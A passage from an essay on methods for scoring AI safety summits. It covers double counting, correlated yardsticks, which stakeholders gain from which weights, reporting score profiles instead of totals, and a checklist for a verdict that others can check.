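Without double counting, Seoul's lead under the risk weights grows from 4 to 6, and New Delhi ties with Bletchley under the inclusion weights. Double counting had understated how well New Delhi does for people who mainly value inclusion.

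For future summits, an assessor could count only governments' promises under "pledges kept" and all company promises under "developers' behaviour". That would remove the worst of the overlap while keeping every yardstick.

Some overlap will remain, because scores on different yardsticks can be correlated even when no achievement is counted twice. *Ratings and Rankings*, a statistical study of composite indices, found that such correlations usually prevent an index's developers from giving each component its stated importance, whatever weights they choose. On almost every yardstick in the scorecard except inclusion, Seoul does at least as well as Bletchley, and Bletchley does better than Paris or New Delhi. The five yardsticks therefore behave more like two, one for results and one for breadth, and choosing weights is mostly a matter of deciding how much each of those two should count.

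### Who gains from which weights

The weight given to each criterion reflects a view of what summits are for, such as reducing severe risks or giving every country a say. Evidence can show how well a summit served either purpose, but not which purpose is right.

People with a stake in the verdict tend to prefer the weights that suit them.

- **Hosts** gain from weight on inclusion, especially if the assessor measures it by signatories. They also gain from weight on institutions if a launch is enough to score well.
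- **Companies** gain from weight on pledges kept when the pledge is to publish a document. They have more to lose if the assessor gives most weight to costly restraint.
- **Safety campaigners** gain from weight on developers' behaviour. No summit scores above 2 there, and a poor result helps the case for binding law.
- **Groups that want more access** gain from weight on inclusion, particularly if it covers civil society as well as governments.

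These people need not be dishonest, since people who spend years on a cause usually believe it matters most. But they should not choose the weights alone or after seeing the totals. The Government Analysis Function has subject experts judge how well each option performs, and the people responsible for the decision say what they value. An assessor of Geneva could do the same by having one group score the evidence and another set the weights. The second group would need to know what a 0 and a 3 mean on each yardstick, but not Geneva's scores.

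### A profile instead of a total

A profile lists the score and reason for each yardstick, like a single column of the scorecard, without adding the scores up. It can leave New Delhi's unfinished entries blank, whereas a total has to count them as failures or ignore them. It also separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. For example, two people can agree that China signed neither Seoul text and still differ on how much that matters.

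ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach* offers a partial solution when criteria conflict. It advises against numerical weights and suggests ranking the criteria by importance in words, which avoids the false precision of claiming that inclusion is worth exactly five times as much as pledges.

The main objection to profiles is that they leave the hard part to the reader. A minister deciding whether to pay for another summit wants an answer, and a newspaper will probably turn five scores into one anyway. An assessor can meet that need by reporting which weights lead to which result. On the original scores, if the other four yardsticks share the remaining weight equally, the winner depends on inclusion's share:

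- below a third, Seoul comes first;
- between a third and 60%, Bletchley does;
- above 60%, New Delhi does.

A profile with these ranges is the best default. It is more informative than any single total because readers can find their own view in it. A single total makes sense only when somebody has to choose between summits and has the authority to set the weights.

### A checklist for a verdict that others can check

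1. Give the date of the verdict and the age of each summit on that date.
2. List the criteria, and mark any that you added after the summit.
3. Give a reason and a source for every score, and leave a blank where it is too early to judge.
4. Assign each achievement to one yardstick, unless a second effect has its own evidence.
5. Publish the weights and minimum conditions, with the names of those who chose them and any stake they have in the result.
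6. Recalculate with weights that an opponent would choose.
7. Name every score that would change the result if it moved by one point.
8. State what new evidence would change your mind, and when it is likely to appear.
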